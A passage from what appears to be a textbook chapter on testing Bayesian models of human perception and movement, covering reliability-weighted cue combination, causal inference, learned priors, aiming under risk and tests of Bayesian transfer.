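Both checks depend on the candidate models and the simulation settings. A model can come out best in every simulated comparison and still be wrong about people if the right model was not among the candidates. Models that are easy to tell apart at one noise level may also be very hard to tell apart at another, so the simulated observers should have about as much noise, and complete about as many trials, as the real participants will.

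## Testing whether the senses are combined by their reliability

A person who looks at a ridge while holding it between finger and thumb has two noisy estimates of its height, one from sight and one from touch. According to the Bayesian account, the person should average the two estimates and weight each by its precision, just as the Gaussian observer averages a measurement with a prior mean. Researchers in this field usually call precision *reliability*. They also assume that the person's prior for the height is flat, so that it drops out of the calculation, and they call the resulting rule *maximum-likelihood estimation*. An experimenter can measure the noise of each sense by testing it alone, so this is one of the few situations in which the Bayesian account predicts behaviour without free parameters.

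### Predicting the combination from each sense alone

The experimenter starts with touch alone. On each trial the participant feels two ridges in succession and says which is taller. One is always 55 mm high and the other varies. The participant picks the varying ridge more often as its height increases, and the experimenter plots the proportion of these answers against height. The height at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the *point of subjective equality*, where the two ridges feel the same. The steepness of the curve gives the noise. The distance from the 50 to the 84 percent point, called the threshold, is √2 times the SD of a single estimate, because both ridges contribute noise. The experimenter then does the same with sight alone.

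The two SDs determine the weights and the combined SD, by the same formulas as for a measurement and a prior. If sight has an SD of 1 mm and touch an SD of 2 mm, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined variance is 0.8 mm², so the combined SD is about 0.89 mm, a little smaller than the SD for sight alone.

Next, the participant sees and feels the ridge at the same time. The experimenter uses a virtual ridge that looks, say, 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high, because if both senses indicated 55 mm, the weighted average would be 55 mm whatever the weights. Someone with the predicted weights should judge the virtual ridge to be as high as an ordinary ridge of 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 mm. The steepness of the new curve shows whether the SD has fallen to 0.89 mm.

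The modeller can calculate both predictions from the single-sense trials, before the participant has done any combined ones. If the match comes out at 55.5 mm, the modeller has no parameter to adjust. The predictions do assume that the noise in the two senses is Gaussian and independent, that each sense is as noisy when used with the other as it is alone, and that the participant takes both signals to come from the same object.

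### Why the weights are not enough

A participant who went by sight on 80 percent of trials and by touch on the rest would also give an average match of 56.8 mm, without averaging the two senses on any trial. This is called *cue switching*, and the scatter of the answers can reveal it. When the senses do not conflict, the variance of the switcher's estimates is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so the SD is 1.26 mm, which is larger than for sight alone. A person who switches with the ideal weights as probabilities always has exactly twice the ideal variance. Switching cannot bring the SD below that of the better sense, so an SD below it is evidence that the person used both senses on the same trial.

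How large a drop to expect depends on how well matched the senses are. In this table the better sense has an SD of 1:

| SD of the worse sense | Ideal weight on the better sense | Ideal combined SD | SD when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.34 |

If one sense is three times as noisy as the other, the ideal observer's estimates are only 5 percent less noisy than those of someone who ignores the noisier sense, and few experiments could detect that difference. Experimenters who want to test the predicted variance therefore try to make the two senses equally noisy.

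The combined variance hardly changes near the ideal weights. Suppose both senses have an SD of 1 and the participant gives sight a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The combined SD is then 0.72 instead of 0.71. A person can weight the senses wrongly and still pass the variance test, so experimenters need the conflict trials as well.

### Sight with touch, and sight with hearing

Ernst and Banks (2002) ran this experiment with four people who did not know its purpose. They saw a virtual bar in a mirror and grasped it with thumb and index finger, while two devices pushed back against the fingertips as a solid bar would. Random dots formed the image of the bar, and the researchers scattered them in depth to create four levels of noise. By touch alone, the threshold was about 8.5 percent of the bar's 55 mm height. By sight alone, it rose from 4 percent with clean dots to 20 percent with the noisiest.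 Based on these rounded figures, the weight on sight should fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the noise increases.

The observed weights roughly matched the predictions. People relied mostly on what they saw when the dots were clean, and mostly on what they felt when the dots were noisiest. The thresholds for sight and touch together were also close to the prediction. The seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, yet none of the four people noticed a conflict.

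Four people is a small sample, but the design rules out a simple habit of weighting the senses in a fixed way. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and the bar was present for only one second, so people had to set the weights within that second. They also had no feedback to teach them what weights would work. The result also made sense of an older finding. When people held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look rectangular, they perceived a rectangle, and psychologists had concluded that vision "captures" touch. On Ernst and Banks's account, vision dominates only when it is much more precise, and touch should dominate when the image is poor enough, as happened in their experiment.

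Ventriloquism looks like another case of capture, since the voice seems to come from the dummy's mouth. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, tested it with brief blobs of light and clicks. Observers said which of two presentations was further to the left. They located clicks alone with an SD of about 6°, small blobs with an SD of about 1°, and very blurred blobs with an SD of about 20°. When a blob and a click were presented together but slightly apart, observers perceived them as closer to the blob if it was small, closer to the click if the blob was very blurred, and in between if the blur was moderate. The theory predicted these shifts closely from the single-sense data.

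For the variance test, Alais and Burr chose the blob that best matched the click for each of six observers. The combined thresholds were lower than the average of the two single-sense thresholds by a factor of 1.425, close to the predicted √2 (1.414). The group also did significantly better with both senses than with each person's better sense (p = 0.01). The evidence for individuals is much weaker. Alais and Burr count two of the six as doing significantly better than with their better sense alone, although only one of the listed p-values is below 0.05. None of the six differed significantly from the ideal either, so for most of them the data could not distinguish ideal combination from reliance on one sense.

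*Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* found a similar result for sight and balance. People judged how far they had moved, and the weights they gave the two senses matched the prediction at three levels of visual quality. At the two higher levels, their thresholds were significantly lower with both senses than with the better one alone. At the lowest level, people relied mainly on balance. The theory predicts little gain when one sense is so much worse, so the lack of a significant gain at that level is only weak evidence against it.

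### Where the prediction fails

A larger repetition of the ventriloquist experiment, *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* (Meijer, Veselič and colleagues, 2019), got a different result. The researchers registered their plan in advance and tested 36 people. They adjusted the blur for each person so that sight and hearing were about equally precise, which maximizes the expected drop in variance. The analysis used 2,600 trials per person. These were mixed with other trials in which the size of the blob kept changing, so that nobody could rely on a stored set of weights.

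The variance fell as predicted, and 24 of the 36 people were significantly more precise with both senses than with their better one. However, people gave sight more weight than they should have. The average error was about one standard deviation of the variation between people, and it was significant in 20 people individually.

These results are compatible because small errors in the weights have little effect on the variance. Meijer and colleagues estimated that their conflict trials could detect an error of only 0.06 in a weight, which would barely change the SD. Their participants therefore combined the senses on single trials with close to the ideal precision, but not with the ideal weights. Battaglia and colleagues had earlier tested ten people and also found that they relied too much on sight. Alais and Burr had trained their observers extensively on locating the clicks, which may have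 taught them to trust their hearing.

Meijer and colleagues offer three explanations for why people relied too much on sight. People may overestimate the precision of sight because it is usually the better guide to where things are. A sound may make people more alert, so that they see better on combined trials than on trials with sight alone. Or people may sometimes doubt that the light and the sound belong together, and then go by the light. Thirteen of the 36 participants had noticed that the two sometimes seemed to come from different places. But the other 23 also relied too much on sight, so noticing the conflict cannot fully explain the result.

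*Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a sense can become noisier when another joins it. Fifteen people located lights and sounds, alone and together. The model fits imply that when both were present, noise was 1.15 times as high for sight and 1.58 times as high for hearing. If the two senses are equally precise alone, those factors would raise the ideal weight on sight from 0.50 to 0.65, in the same direction as the error that Meijer and colleagues found. But they would also raise the combined SD from 0.71 to 0.93 of the single-sense value, and Meijer and colleagues saw no such loss of precision. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks were different. The great attraction of the design is that measurements of each sense alone should predict performance with both together, but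 they don't always do so accurately if noise can change this much between conditions.

Differences in response time can also distort the comparison. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, people judged their direction of travel from sight and balance and chose when to answer. No one had a significantly lower threshold with both senses than with the better one, and with the clearest images nearly everyone did worse than with sight alone. These results fail the standard test for optimal combination. The paper argues that people used the extra information to answer sooner instead of more accurately, and a model that accumulates evidence optimally over time accounts for both their choices and their speed. This is a reasonable account of what people were trying to do, but it is also another case in which researchers responded to a departure from an optimal model by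 developing a more elaborate one.

Some failures seem to come more from a lack of practice. Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025), in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, asked 30 people to judge which of two jars of sand was heavier by looking, by holding, or both. People were more precise with both than with their better single sense, but significantly less precise than the ideal. The researchers then gave another 30 people jars with printed lines whose angle indicated the weight. After about an hour's training, these people could judge weight from the lines, but they were no more precise with the lines and the feel of the jar together than with the feel alone. In other experiments, mostly on judging where something is, adults have combined a new signal with a familiar one after brief training, so an hour is sometimes enough.

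Children take years to start averaging their senses. When judging size by sight and touch, those under about eight tend to rely on one sense. Alais and Burr (2019) suggest that the senses must first calibrate each other, and that combining them is of little use until then. As a child's hand grows, for instance, the same angle between the fingers comes to mean a wider object. Comparing sight and touch at that stage reveals the error, which averaging would mix into the estimate. This explanation is plausible, and it would make the child's behaviour sensible in the long run. However, a researcher who judged children only by the precision of their answers would call the same behaviour suboptimal, and avoiding that verdict requires an added assumption about the child's goals.

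It is hard to say how often the theory fails. Meijer and colleagues cite six further studies, across several pairs of senses and tasks, in which people gave one signal too much weight. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* describes such reports as numerous, but adds that these studies could not distinguish a wrong strategy from the right one carried out imprecisely. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* finds that people combine signals optimally in many cases and depart from this in some. It notes that people can also appear to depart from it when they combine signals ideally but the noise is not Gaussian.

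Counting successes and failures would be misleading anyway, because in most of these experiments the ideal is the null hypothesis. A researcher with few participants and noisy measurements will usually fail to reject it and may report that people are optimal. The studies with six or fewer participants provide little evidence about errors as small as the one Meijer and colleagues detected with 36. It seems well established that adults often gain precision from a second familiar sense and shift their reliance toward whichever sense is clearer, but much less well established that they match the formula exactly.

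### Judging whether two signals share a source

The averaging rule assumes that both signals come from the same thing, but often they don't. *Changing the Tendency to Integrate the Senses* gives the example of a video call where several people talk at once, and a listener has to match each voice to a face before lip movements can help. People evidently do something similar in the laboratory. Combining sight and touch improves precision by nearly the ideal amount when the two signals coincide in space, but Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that the combination depends on how close together the signals are.

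Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, added this judgement to the model. Their ideal observer begins with a prior probability, p_common, that a flash and a sound have a single source. It then compares how probable the two measurements would be with one source and with two. A wide gap between the measured directions is improbable if there is only one source, so it lowers the posterior probability of one. The observer also works out where the sound would be in each case: the precision-weighted average of both signals if there is one source, and the estimate from hearing alone if there are two. Its answer is

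estimate = P(one source) × estimate if one + P(two sources) × estimate if two.

In their experiment, 19 people saw a flash, heard a burst of noise, or both, at any of five positions from 10° left to 10° right, and pressed buttons to report where each was. On average, the fitted SDs were 2.14° for sight and 9.2° for hearing. The observer also expected things to be near straight ahead, with a prior SD of 12.3°, and p_common was 0.28. With those values, and a flash measured straight ahead, the flash should pull the estimated position of the sound as follows:

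| Gap between the measured directions | Probability of one source | Pull of the flash | Pull if the observer always fused the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.37 | 1.1° | 3.0° |
| 10° | 0.31 | 1.8° | 5.9° |
| 20° | 0.14 | 1.6° | 11.8° |
| 30° | 0.03 | 0.5° | 17.7° |

The pull keeps growing with the gap for an observer who always fuses the signals, but it grows and then fades for one who doubts that they share a source. People's answers were much closer to the second pattern, and the review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) describes the same gradual change from combining to separating across many experiments. Körding and colleagues' model explained 97 percent of the variance in the responses. Its log-likelihood per person was on average 311 higher than that of a model that always fuses, 25 higher than that of one that never does, and 18 higher than that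 of the best model with a prior borrowed from earlier work.

This revision gives the theory more freedom to fit the data, and that freedom, rather than a new prediction, may be what rescues it. Körding and colleagues fitted all four parameters to the trials with both signals. They set the single-sense trials aside because people might have attended differently in them, so they lost the parameter-free prediction that made the original test so strong. To check for overfitting, they fitted the model to half of the data and predicted the other half, where it still explained 96 percent of the variance. This shows that the parameters were stable, but both halves came from the same people doing the same task, so a flexible model of the wrong kind could also have passed.

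The main evidence for a new prediction comes from a different experiment, in which people pointed to the sound and also reported whether the light and the sound had a common cause. When they reported separate causes, they pointed to the far side of the sound, away from the light. The causal inference model predicts this, whereas no model that simply averages the signals does. The bias arises because noise in the heard position affects which trials are reported as having separate causes. Suppose the light is 5° to the right and the sound is straight ahead. When noise shifts the heard position rightward, it lands near the light and the observer infers one cause. The trials on which the observer infers two causes are therefore mostly those when noise shifted the heard position to the left. The model explained 87 percent of the variance in these biases and 72 percent in the reports of a common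 cause.

This is a success for the model, since nobody had built it to produce the effect. But the evidence is weaker than it might be, because the data already existed and Körding and colleagues tuned two of the model's parameters to them (they took the noise in hearing and pointing from single-sense trials). More importantly, the selection effect can arise without Bayes' rule. An observer who reported two sources whenever the measured gap exceeded a fixed threshold, say 8°, would show it too, because that rule also sorts trials by how noise shifted the sound's measured position.

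An experimenter could tell these observers apart by changing the noise. As the light becomes more blurred, a Bayesian observer should tolerate wider gaps before inferring two sources, while an observer with a fixed limit would not. The experimenter could also change how often the signals coincide. In Körding and colleagues' experiment, the signals coincided on about one trial in five, not far from the fitted p_common of 0.28. But the researchers kept that proportion constant, so the two values could be similar by chance. If p_common followed the true proportion across several conditions, it would look much less like a parameter added to improve the fit.

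Liu and colleagues partly restored the constraint. The standard model, with a Gaussian prior and the same noise in every direction, fitted even their single-sense data badly, so they estimated the shapes of the noise and the prior from those trials and used them almost unchanged for the trials with both signals. The model then captured most of the results, including the way the pull fades as the gap between the signals widens. But the fit required letting the overall noise of each sense change, and assuming that people stretched the range of heard positions by about 40 percent, roughly enough to match the wider range of the lights. A model observer that picks one of the two interpretations at random, according to its probability, also fitted about as well as one that averages them. With that many adjustable parts, the good fit supports the view that people take into account the quality of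 the signals and the gap between them, but it is weaker evidence for any particular Bayesian calculation.

Ernst and Banks pointed out in 2002 that interactions between groups of neurons could also produce the right weights for the original averaging rule without anything in the brain computing a variance. *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* (2025) offers a worked-out mechanism in which many detectors, each tuned to one region of space, respond to how closely the light and sound there vary together over time. Pooled over time, their responses reproduce the maximum-likelihood prediction for where people locate a combined flash and sound. The paper also extends the mechanism to separating signals that don't belong together.

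## Testing whether learned expectations and costs guide movement and perception

The standard experiments on combining the senses assume a flat prior, so they reveal little about how people use their existing expectations. Experimenters can study expectations by teaching people new ones. They choose a distribution for the position of a target or the size of a hidden disturbance, and people learn it over hundreds of trials from the results of their own movements. The modeller then uses that distribution as the prior, which leaves one less assumption to adjust after seeing the data.

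### Reaching with a displaced cursor

In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) had ten people reach for a target 20 cm away with the right index finger. A mirror hid the arm, and a cursor represented the fingertip. When the finger started moving, the cursor disappeared and the computer displaced it to the right by an amount that varied between trials, with a mean of 1 cm and an SD of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor reappeared for a tenth of a second. People could then adjust their aim during the second half of the movement to land the hidden cursor on the target.

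On half of the trials, the flash was a small, sharp sphere. On the rest, it was a cloud of 25 faint spheres with an SD of 1 cm, a cloud twice as wide, or omitted. Participants saw where the cursor landed only on trials with the sharp flash. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the analysis used the last 1,000. Afterwards, all ten said they had been unaware of the displacement.

When there was no flash, the best guess about the displacement is the prior mean. People then pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, so they had learned the mean of 1 cm almost exactly. When there was a flash, the ideal observer averages what it saw with the prior mean, and the cursor misses the target by whatever the estimate gets wrong. Averaged over trials, the miss is

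miss = (1 − w) × (true displacement − 1 cm),

where w is the weight on the measurement in the Gaussian formula. Plotted against the true displacement, this is a straight line that crosses zero at 1 cm and gets steeper as the flash gets blurrier.

Two rivals to the Bayesian account predict different slopes. In the first, people correct fully for the displacement they see. They hit the target on average, so the slope is zero for every kind of flash and blur only adds scatter. In the second, people learn by trial and error how far to correct for each displacement, without using a prior or uncertainty. They could match the Bayesian slope for sharp flashes. But Körding and Wolpert hid the final position after blurred flashes, so people had no feedback from which to learn a separate correction for those flashes. They would therefore apply the same correction to all flashes, and the slopes would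 be equal.

In fact the slope rose significantly at each step from sharp flash to no flash, and the lines crossed zero close to 1 cm. Both rivals fail. Körding and Wolpert then worked backwards from the slopes to the sensory uncertainty that a Bayesian observer would need to produce them:

| Flash | Fitted sensory SD | Implied weight on the flash | Implied miss at a displacement of 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
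| Sharp | 0.36 cm | 0.66 | 0.34 cm |
| Narrow cloud | 0.67 cm | 0.36 | 0.64 cm |
| Wide cloud | 0.80 cm | 0.28 | 0.72 cm |
| None | – | 0 | 1.00 cm |

Any rising set of slopes would have yielded a rising set of SDs, so these SDs are not an independent check. Körding and Wolpert acknowledge this. They had no direct measure of sensory uncertainty, and they describe the match to the Bayesian model as qualitative.

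There is some reason to doubt that it is exact. Someone who averaged all 25 spheres could locate the centre of the narrow cloud to within about 0.2 cm. Combined with the noise for a sharp flash, that gives an SD of about 0.41 cm and a miss of 0.40 cm instead of 0.64 cm. People may be unable to average a cloud they see for a tenth of a second, or they may have trusted it less than they should have. A general habit of relying less on blurry things would also make the slopes rise, much as the straight-line rule mimics the Bayesian weights. Still, the experiment shows convincingly that people learned the average displacement and relied on it more when they saw less.

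### Priors with more than one peak

A prior with two peaks makes a more distinctive prediction. For six other people, the displacements clustered around 2 cm to the left and 2 cm to the right, and the cursor was rarely near the finger. Suppose the sensory SD is 1 cm and the flash appears 1 cm to the right. An observer who has learned both peaks concludes that the displacement probably belongs to the right-hand cluster and raises the estimate to about 1.7 cm, whereas one who has learned only the average and the overall spread lowers it to 0.8 cm.

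People's errors followed the curved pattern that the two-peaked prior predicts, and the fitted peaks were 4.8 cm apart, compared with a true distance of 4 cm. In Körding and Wolpert's companion paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Human Sensorimotor Processing*, the two-peaked model had an average error of 0.14 cm, compared with 0.19 cm for a single-peaked model, although the single-peaked model fit one of the six people well. Six more people practised with three peaks but learned them only partly, and their fitted peaks were significantly too close together.

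This result is weaker evidence for Bayesian computation than it appears. To speed up learning, the researchers showed the final position on every trial, and they used only one level of blur. Under those conditions, a person could learn the right correction for each seen displacement by trial and error. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out this explanation, which the first experiment was designed to exclude.

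People learned slowly. At first they behaved as though the cursor could hardly be displaced, and mostly ignored the flash. Their average error fell from 1.97 to 0.84 cm over 4,000 trials, and the two-peaked model gained most of its advantage after the first 2,000, which was also after a night's sleep. People evidently arrive with expectations, so an experimenter who teaches a prior is changing an existing one. Turnham, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Inferring Visuomotor Priors for Sensorimotor Learning*, developed a way to estimate these expectations by having people reach under many different mappings between the real and the seen position of the hand.

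### Aiming when a miss is costly

In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested whether people allow for the scatter of their own movements, which they can learn about only by watching themselves. Participants had to touch a screen quickly. They earned 100 points for landing in a green circle and lost up to 500 for landing in a red circle that partly overlapped it. Aiming at the middle of the green circle is too risky if the hand is unsteady, but aiming too far from the red circle means missing the green one.

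A simpler layout shows how the best aim depends on the scatter. Suppose a strip 20 mm wide pays 100 points, landing to its left costs 500 and landing to its right pays nothing. Straying over the left edge then costs 600 points in all, six times as much as straying over the right edge. If the landing points have an SD of σ, the best aim lies to the right of the strip's centre by

shift = (σ² / 20) × ln 6.

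The shift is 1.4 mm for an SD of 4 mm and 5.7 mm for an SD of 8 mm. People did shift their aim away from the red circle, and their winnings ranged from 92.0 to 106.9 percent of the ideal aim's expected winnings (luck can push the figure above 100). *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* also reports that aim points moved away from the penalty, whichever side it was on.

People can earn close to the maximum without knowing their own scatter accurately. In the strip example, someone whose SD is 4 mm but who believes it is 3 mm still earns 99.7 percent of the maximum, and someone who aims at the centre earns 98.5 percent. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, made the same point about the original task by simulating a person who wrongly believed that the landing points were spread evenly within a disc. This person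 earned 97 percent of the maximum, too close for the experiment to have detected the difference.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested more directly whether people know their own scatter. Eighteen people practised hitting a target under time pressure, and everyone's landing points scattered more vertically than horizontally. The researchers then showed them pairs of shapes, a rectangle and a circle, and asked which would be easier to hit. Participants knew they would later be paid for hitting some of the targets they chose. Someone who knew about the vertical scatter should prefer an upright rectangle to a flat one of the same size. Eight of the 18 chose the shape with the larger area. The other ten took their scatter into account, but all of them underestimated how elongated it was, and eight of them treated it as round. Participants had just seen where many of their own movements landed,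 so lack of information can't easily explain the mistake.

Practice doesn't necessarily correct the aim either. In Ota, Shinya and Kudo's *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (2016), 15 people tried to press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal. The score rose to 100 as the press approached that moment but was zero if the press came later, so the best time to aim for depended on how variable a person's timing was. After 2,250 trials over nine days, people's timing was steadier, but ten of the 15 still aimed too early or too late. Most of those who took too much risk on the first day still did on the last. When the score fell off equally on both sides, the same people's average timing did not differ significantly from the ideal.

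Ota and colleagues explain the persistent errors by assuming that people value points unequally, so that for some of them 100 points are worth much more than twice as much as 50. This may be right, but they fitted each person's valuation to the same aim points they wanted to explain, which is like changing a loss function to fit a bias. The explanation would be more convincing if the fitted valuation also predicted that person's choices in a different task.

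In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) directly changed how scattered people's eye movements appeared to be. They had 120 people move their eyes to a bar. Landing on one half earned points, and landing on the other half lost twice as many. Both amounts increased towards the middle. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers added random errors with an SD of 0.5° to the feedback. People moved their average aim further from the penalty, but only by 0.09°, when the ideal shift was between 0.24° and 0.28°. The researchers had told them that a new algorithm was now calculating where they looked, so some may have blamed the algorithm for the extra errors.

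Performance also depended on the type of feedback. People who saw the average, range and middle half of their last 30 landing points had the information they needed to estimate their own scatter, but they did no better than others. The best group saw only the points earned on each trial. These results are easier to explain if people adjust their aim in response to wins and losses than if they calculate it from an estimate of their scatter, although the summary may have been hard to read.

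### Swapping one part for another

People who have merely learned a response to each practised situation should struggle when the situation changes. Suppose the prior SD can be 1 or 2 and the cue's SD can also be 1 or 2. An experimenter trains people on two of the four combinations:

| Prior SD | Cue SD | Ideal weight on the cue | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
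| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | No |

Someone who always gives the cue half of the weight performs perfectly throughout the training, and so does someone who uses a *lookup table*, a stored response for each practised combination of prior and cue noise. When the experimenter introduces the other combinations, a Bayesian observer who has learned the two priors and knows how noisy the cues are should change the weight at once, while the other two need more feedback.

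Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed tests of this kind, now called tests of *Bayesian transfer*. They regard near-ideal performance as necessary but weak evidence for the claim that perception works by Bayesian calculation. They describe a process that combines cues almost ideally but works little like that calculation.

An early test, reported in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020), supported transfer. People first practised with one prior and two kinds of cue, one more precise than the other. The prior then changed, and for 200 trials they saw it with only one of the cues. When the other cue returned, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight from before. A table with a separate entry for each pairing of prior and cue could not produce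 that result. But someone who had merely learned to trust all cues slightly more or less would also have passed, so the size of the change matters as well as its direction.

Kiryakova and colleagues ran a harder test of their own, in which 26 people searched for a hidden octopus using eight dots scattered around its true position. A black octopus and a white one tended to hide in different places, and one strayed further from its usual place than the other. After 900 trials, the researchers introduced a much wider scatter of dots. By the Gaussian formula, the weight people gave the dots should then have fallen from 0.47 to 0.18 for the octopus with the narrow prior, and from 0.85 to 0.58 for the other, but it did not fall significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that one octopus strayed further than the other, and the weight did fall, though it remained much too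 high. People also relied too much on the dots in a third experiment, in which they saw every width of scatter from the start. They therefore never fully learned the task, so a failure to transfer what they had learned to the new scatter cannot be the only explanation.

In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two problems. They estimated the prior and cue noise each person seemed to be using, then calculated how much that person's weight should change in an unpractised combination. The transfer score is the actual change divided by the predicted change. If the weight should fall by 0.3 but falls by 0.15, the score is 0.5. People who learned the two priors one after the other scored 0.59 on average, and people who learned them mixed together scored 0.46, a difference that was not significant. Both scores were clearly above 0 and below 1.

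In their second experiment, people met a new level of scatter. They did better when it fell between two levels they had practised than when it lay outside that range, but fell short of the ideal in both cases. A second set of data gave the same results. One would expect this pattern from someone who interpolates between learned responses. Someone who applied Bayes' rule with an accurate sense of the new scatter would do equally well inside and outside the range. But a Bayesian observer who misjudged an unfamiliar scatter would also do worse outside it, so the result doesn't completely rule out Bayesian inference.

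### Where the errors arise

People who use a taught prior imperfectly may have learned it badly or may be bad at calculating with it. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) distinguished these possibilities in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* by showing people the prior. On each trial, the screen showed a noisy cue to the target's location and how probable the target was at each location, so nobody had to learn or remember the prior. The prior changed from trial to trial and could have one peak or two.

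People still fell short of the ideal, but they did about as well with two-peaked priors as with simple ones. This suggests that people in other experiments struggled with complicated priors mainly because they had to learn them, which fits Körding and Wolpert's finding that even a two-peaked prior took thousands of trials to learn.

The comparison of model observers also identified the source of the remaining errors. It provided evidence against models that choose each answer with its posterior probability and models that average a few samples drawn from the posterior. The best model combined a noisy reading of the displayed prior with noise in the decision itself. But every model applied Bayes' rule, so the comparison can't show that people do.

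### Priors from everyday life

People already hold many expectations before an experiment begins, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour instead of teaching them. The best-known example is the expectation that things move slowly. Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson modelled it in 2002 with a prior centred on zero speed and measurements that become noisier at low contrast. If the prior has an SD of 4° per second and the measurement SD is 1° per second at high contrast and 2° per second at low contrast, the estimates are 94 and 80 percent of the measured speed. A faint pattern moving at 10° per second would then look about as fast as a clear one moving at 8.5° per second.

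Their model also explains illusions of direction. When viewers see only a straight edge, they can detect only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge. Many velocities are compatible with that motion, and the prior favours the slowest. A thin, slanted rhombus moving sideways appears to move sideways at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. The model explains this with the same prior and assumption about noise. An assumption that explains several unrelated illusions is much more credible than one introduced to explain a single bias.

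Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) inferred the shape of the prior instead of assuming it. People compared the speeds of two patterns that differed in contrast, and the researchers used both the average bias and the variability of the choices to separate the prior from the noise. The resulting prior favoured slow speeds but fell off more gradually than a Gaussian, so fast motion was less improbable than Weiss and colleagues had assumed. In other experiments, faint, fast patterns looked too fast, which remains a problem for any prior that favours slow speeds. Comparing the inferred prior with the speeds at which images cross people's eyes in daily life would provide an independent check.

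### Biases that point away from the prior

The slow-speed prior pulls estimates toward common values, but some biases push them away from common values. Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in everyday scenes, yet a line tilted slightly away from vertical tends to look more tilted than it is. Wei and Stocker (2015) derived such biases from *efficient coding*, the idea that a sensory system with limited capacity should represent common values most precisely.

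In their model, the prior determines the noise as well as the expectations. Imagine an internal scale on which each step covers an equal share of the prior probability, with the same amount of noise everywhere. Common tilts get many steps and rare tilts get few, so the same noise on the scale amounts to a larger error in degrees where tilts are rare. The likelihood is then lopsided, with a long tail toward the rarer values. That tail pulls the average of the posterior away from the prior's peak, and it outweighs the opposite pull of the prior itself. If the noise is small and the observer reports the posterior mean, the result is approximately

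bias = ½ × the slope of D²,

where D is the SD of the noise, in degrees, at each tilt. For example, if D is 2° at some tilt and grows by 0.1° with every further degree from vertical, people should see that tilt as 0.2° further from vertical than it is.

The model also predicts that the direction of the bias depends on where the noise arises. Random variation in the stimulus, such as slight differences in tilt among many short lines in a patch, arises before the observer encodes the stimulus on the uneven scale. Adding such variation should therefore pull estimates toward common values, while adding noise inside the observer should push them away. Earlier accounts that used only a prior did not predict this difference. Two years later, Wei and Stocker presented the relation between bias and noise as a general law and reported that it agreed with measurements of many perceptual qualities.

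The model partly accommodates known results and partly makes new predictions. Wei and Stocker built it when the bias away from vertical was already known, and they compared their 2015 predictions with published data. But the model doesn't let them adjust the noise separately from the prior, as earlier modellers could. An experimenter can therefore measure how finely people distinguish tilts and use the result to predict their bias in a separate task, and this prediction could easily turn out wrong.

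A modeller who chose the loss function after seeing the data could still explain a bias in either direction. With the same prior and noise, an observer who reports the most probable tilt instead of the posterior mean would be biased *toward* the peak, by half as much. The account also does not obviously cover every bias that runs against expectation. When people lift two boxes of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, although they expected it to be lighter. That expectation is about how weight relates to size, which a finer scale for common weights does not capture.

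### How much people's internal models contain

A Bayesian observer needs an *internal model*, a representation of how causes in the world produce sensory input. People might model only the quantity relevant to the current decision, or they might track many quantities and the uncertainty of each. Someone who has stored only what one task requires has little knowledge to transfer when the task changes.

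Körding and Wolpert's results cannot settle how far people represent probabilities. Lee and colleagues cite them among findings that arise only after many presentations, which critics regard as a weakness in the evidence. A better test would show people something new on each trial. Yang, Bill and colleagues (2021), in *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference*, had 12 people watch three dots move around a circle for four seconds. The dots could move independently, all together, as a pair plus a separate dot, or as a pair nested within a motion shared by all three. People had to identify which of these structures they saw, and they could not do so from any single dot's motion.

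The researchers used an ideal observer that compared how probable the dots' paths were under each structure, and they added biases, decision noise and occasional guesses. This model predicted which structures people would confuse. It also predicted people's answers to individual scenes better than when the researchers shuffled those answers among scenes of the same type. When the same scene came up again, though, people gave the same answer only 65 percent of the time. The researchers had told them about the four structures and revealed the right answer after every trial, so the result shows that people can use such a model when they know what to look for.

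Koblinger (2024), in his thesis *In search of uncertainty*, makes the stronger claim that people use elaborate internal models even when they do not need to. He argues that existing behavioural evidence is too weak to show whether people represent uncertainty about everything they perceive or only about the decision at hand. His own experiments suggest that people represent uncertainty about several features of an image at once. He finds that when people report how sure they are of a pattern's orientation, they draw on uncertainty about the orientation itself rather than simply using contrast as a stand-in.

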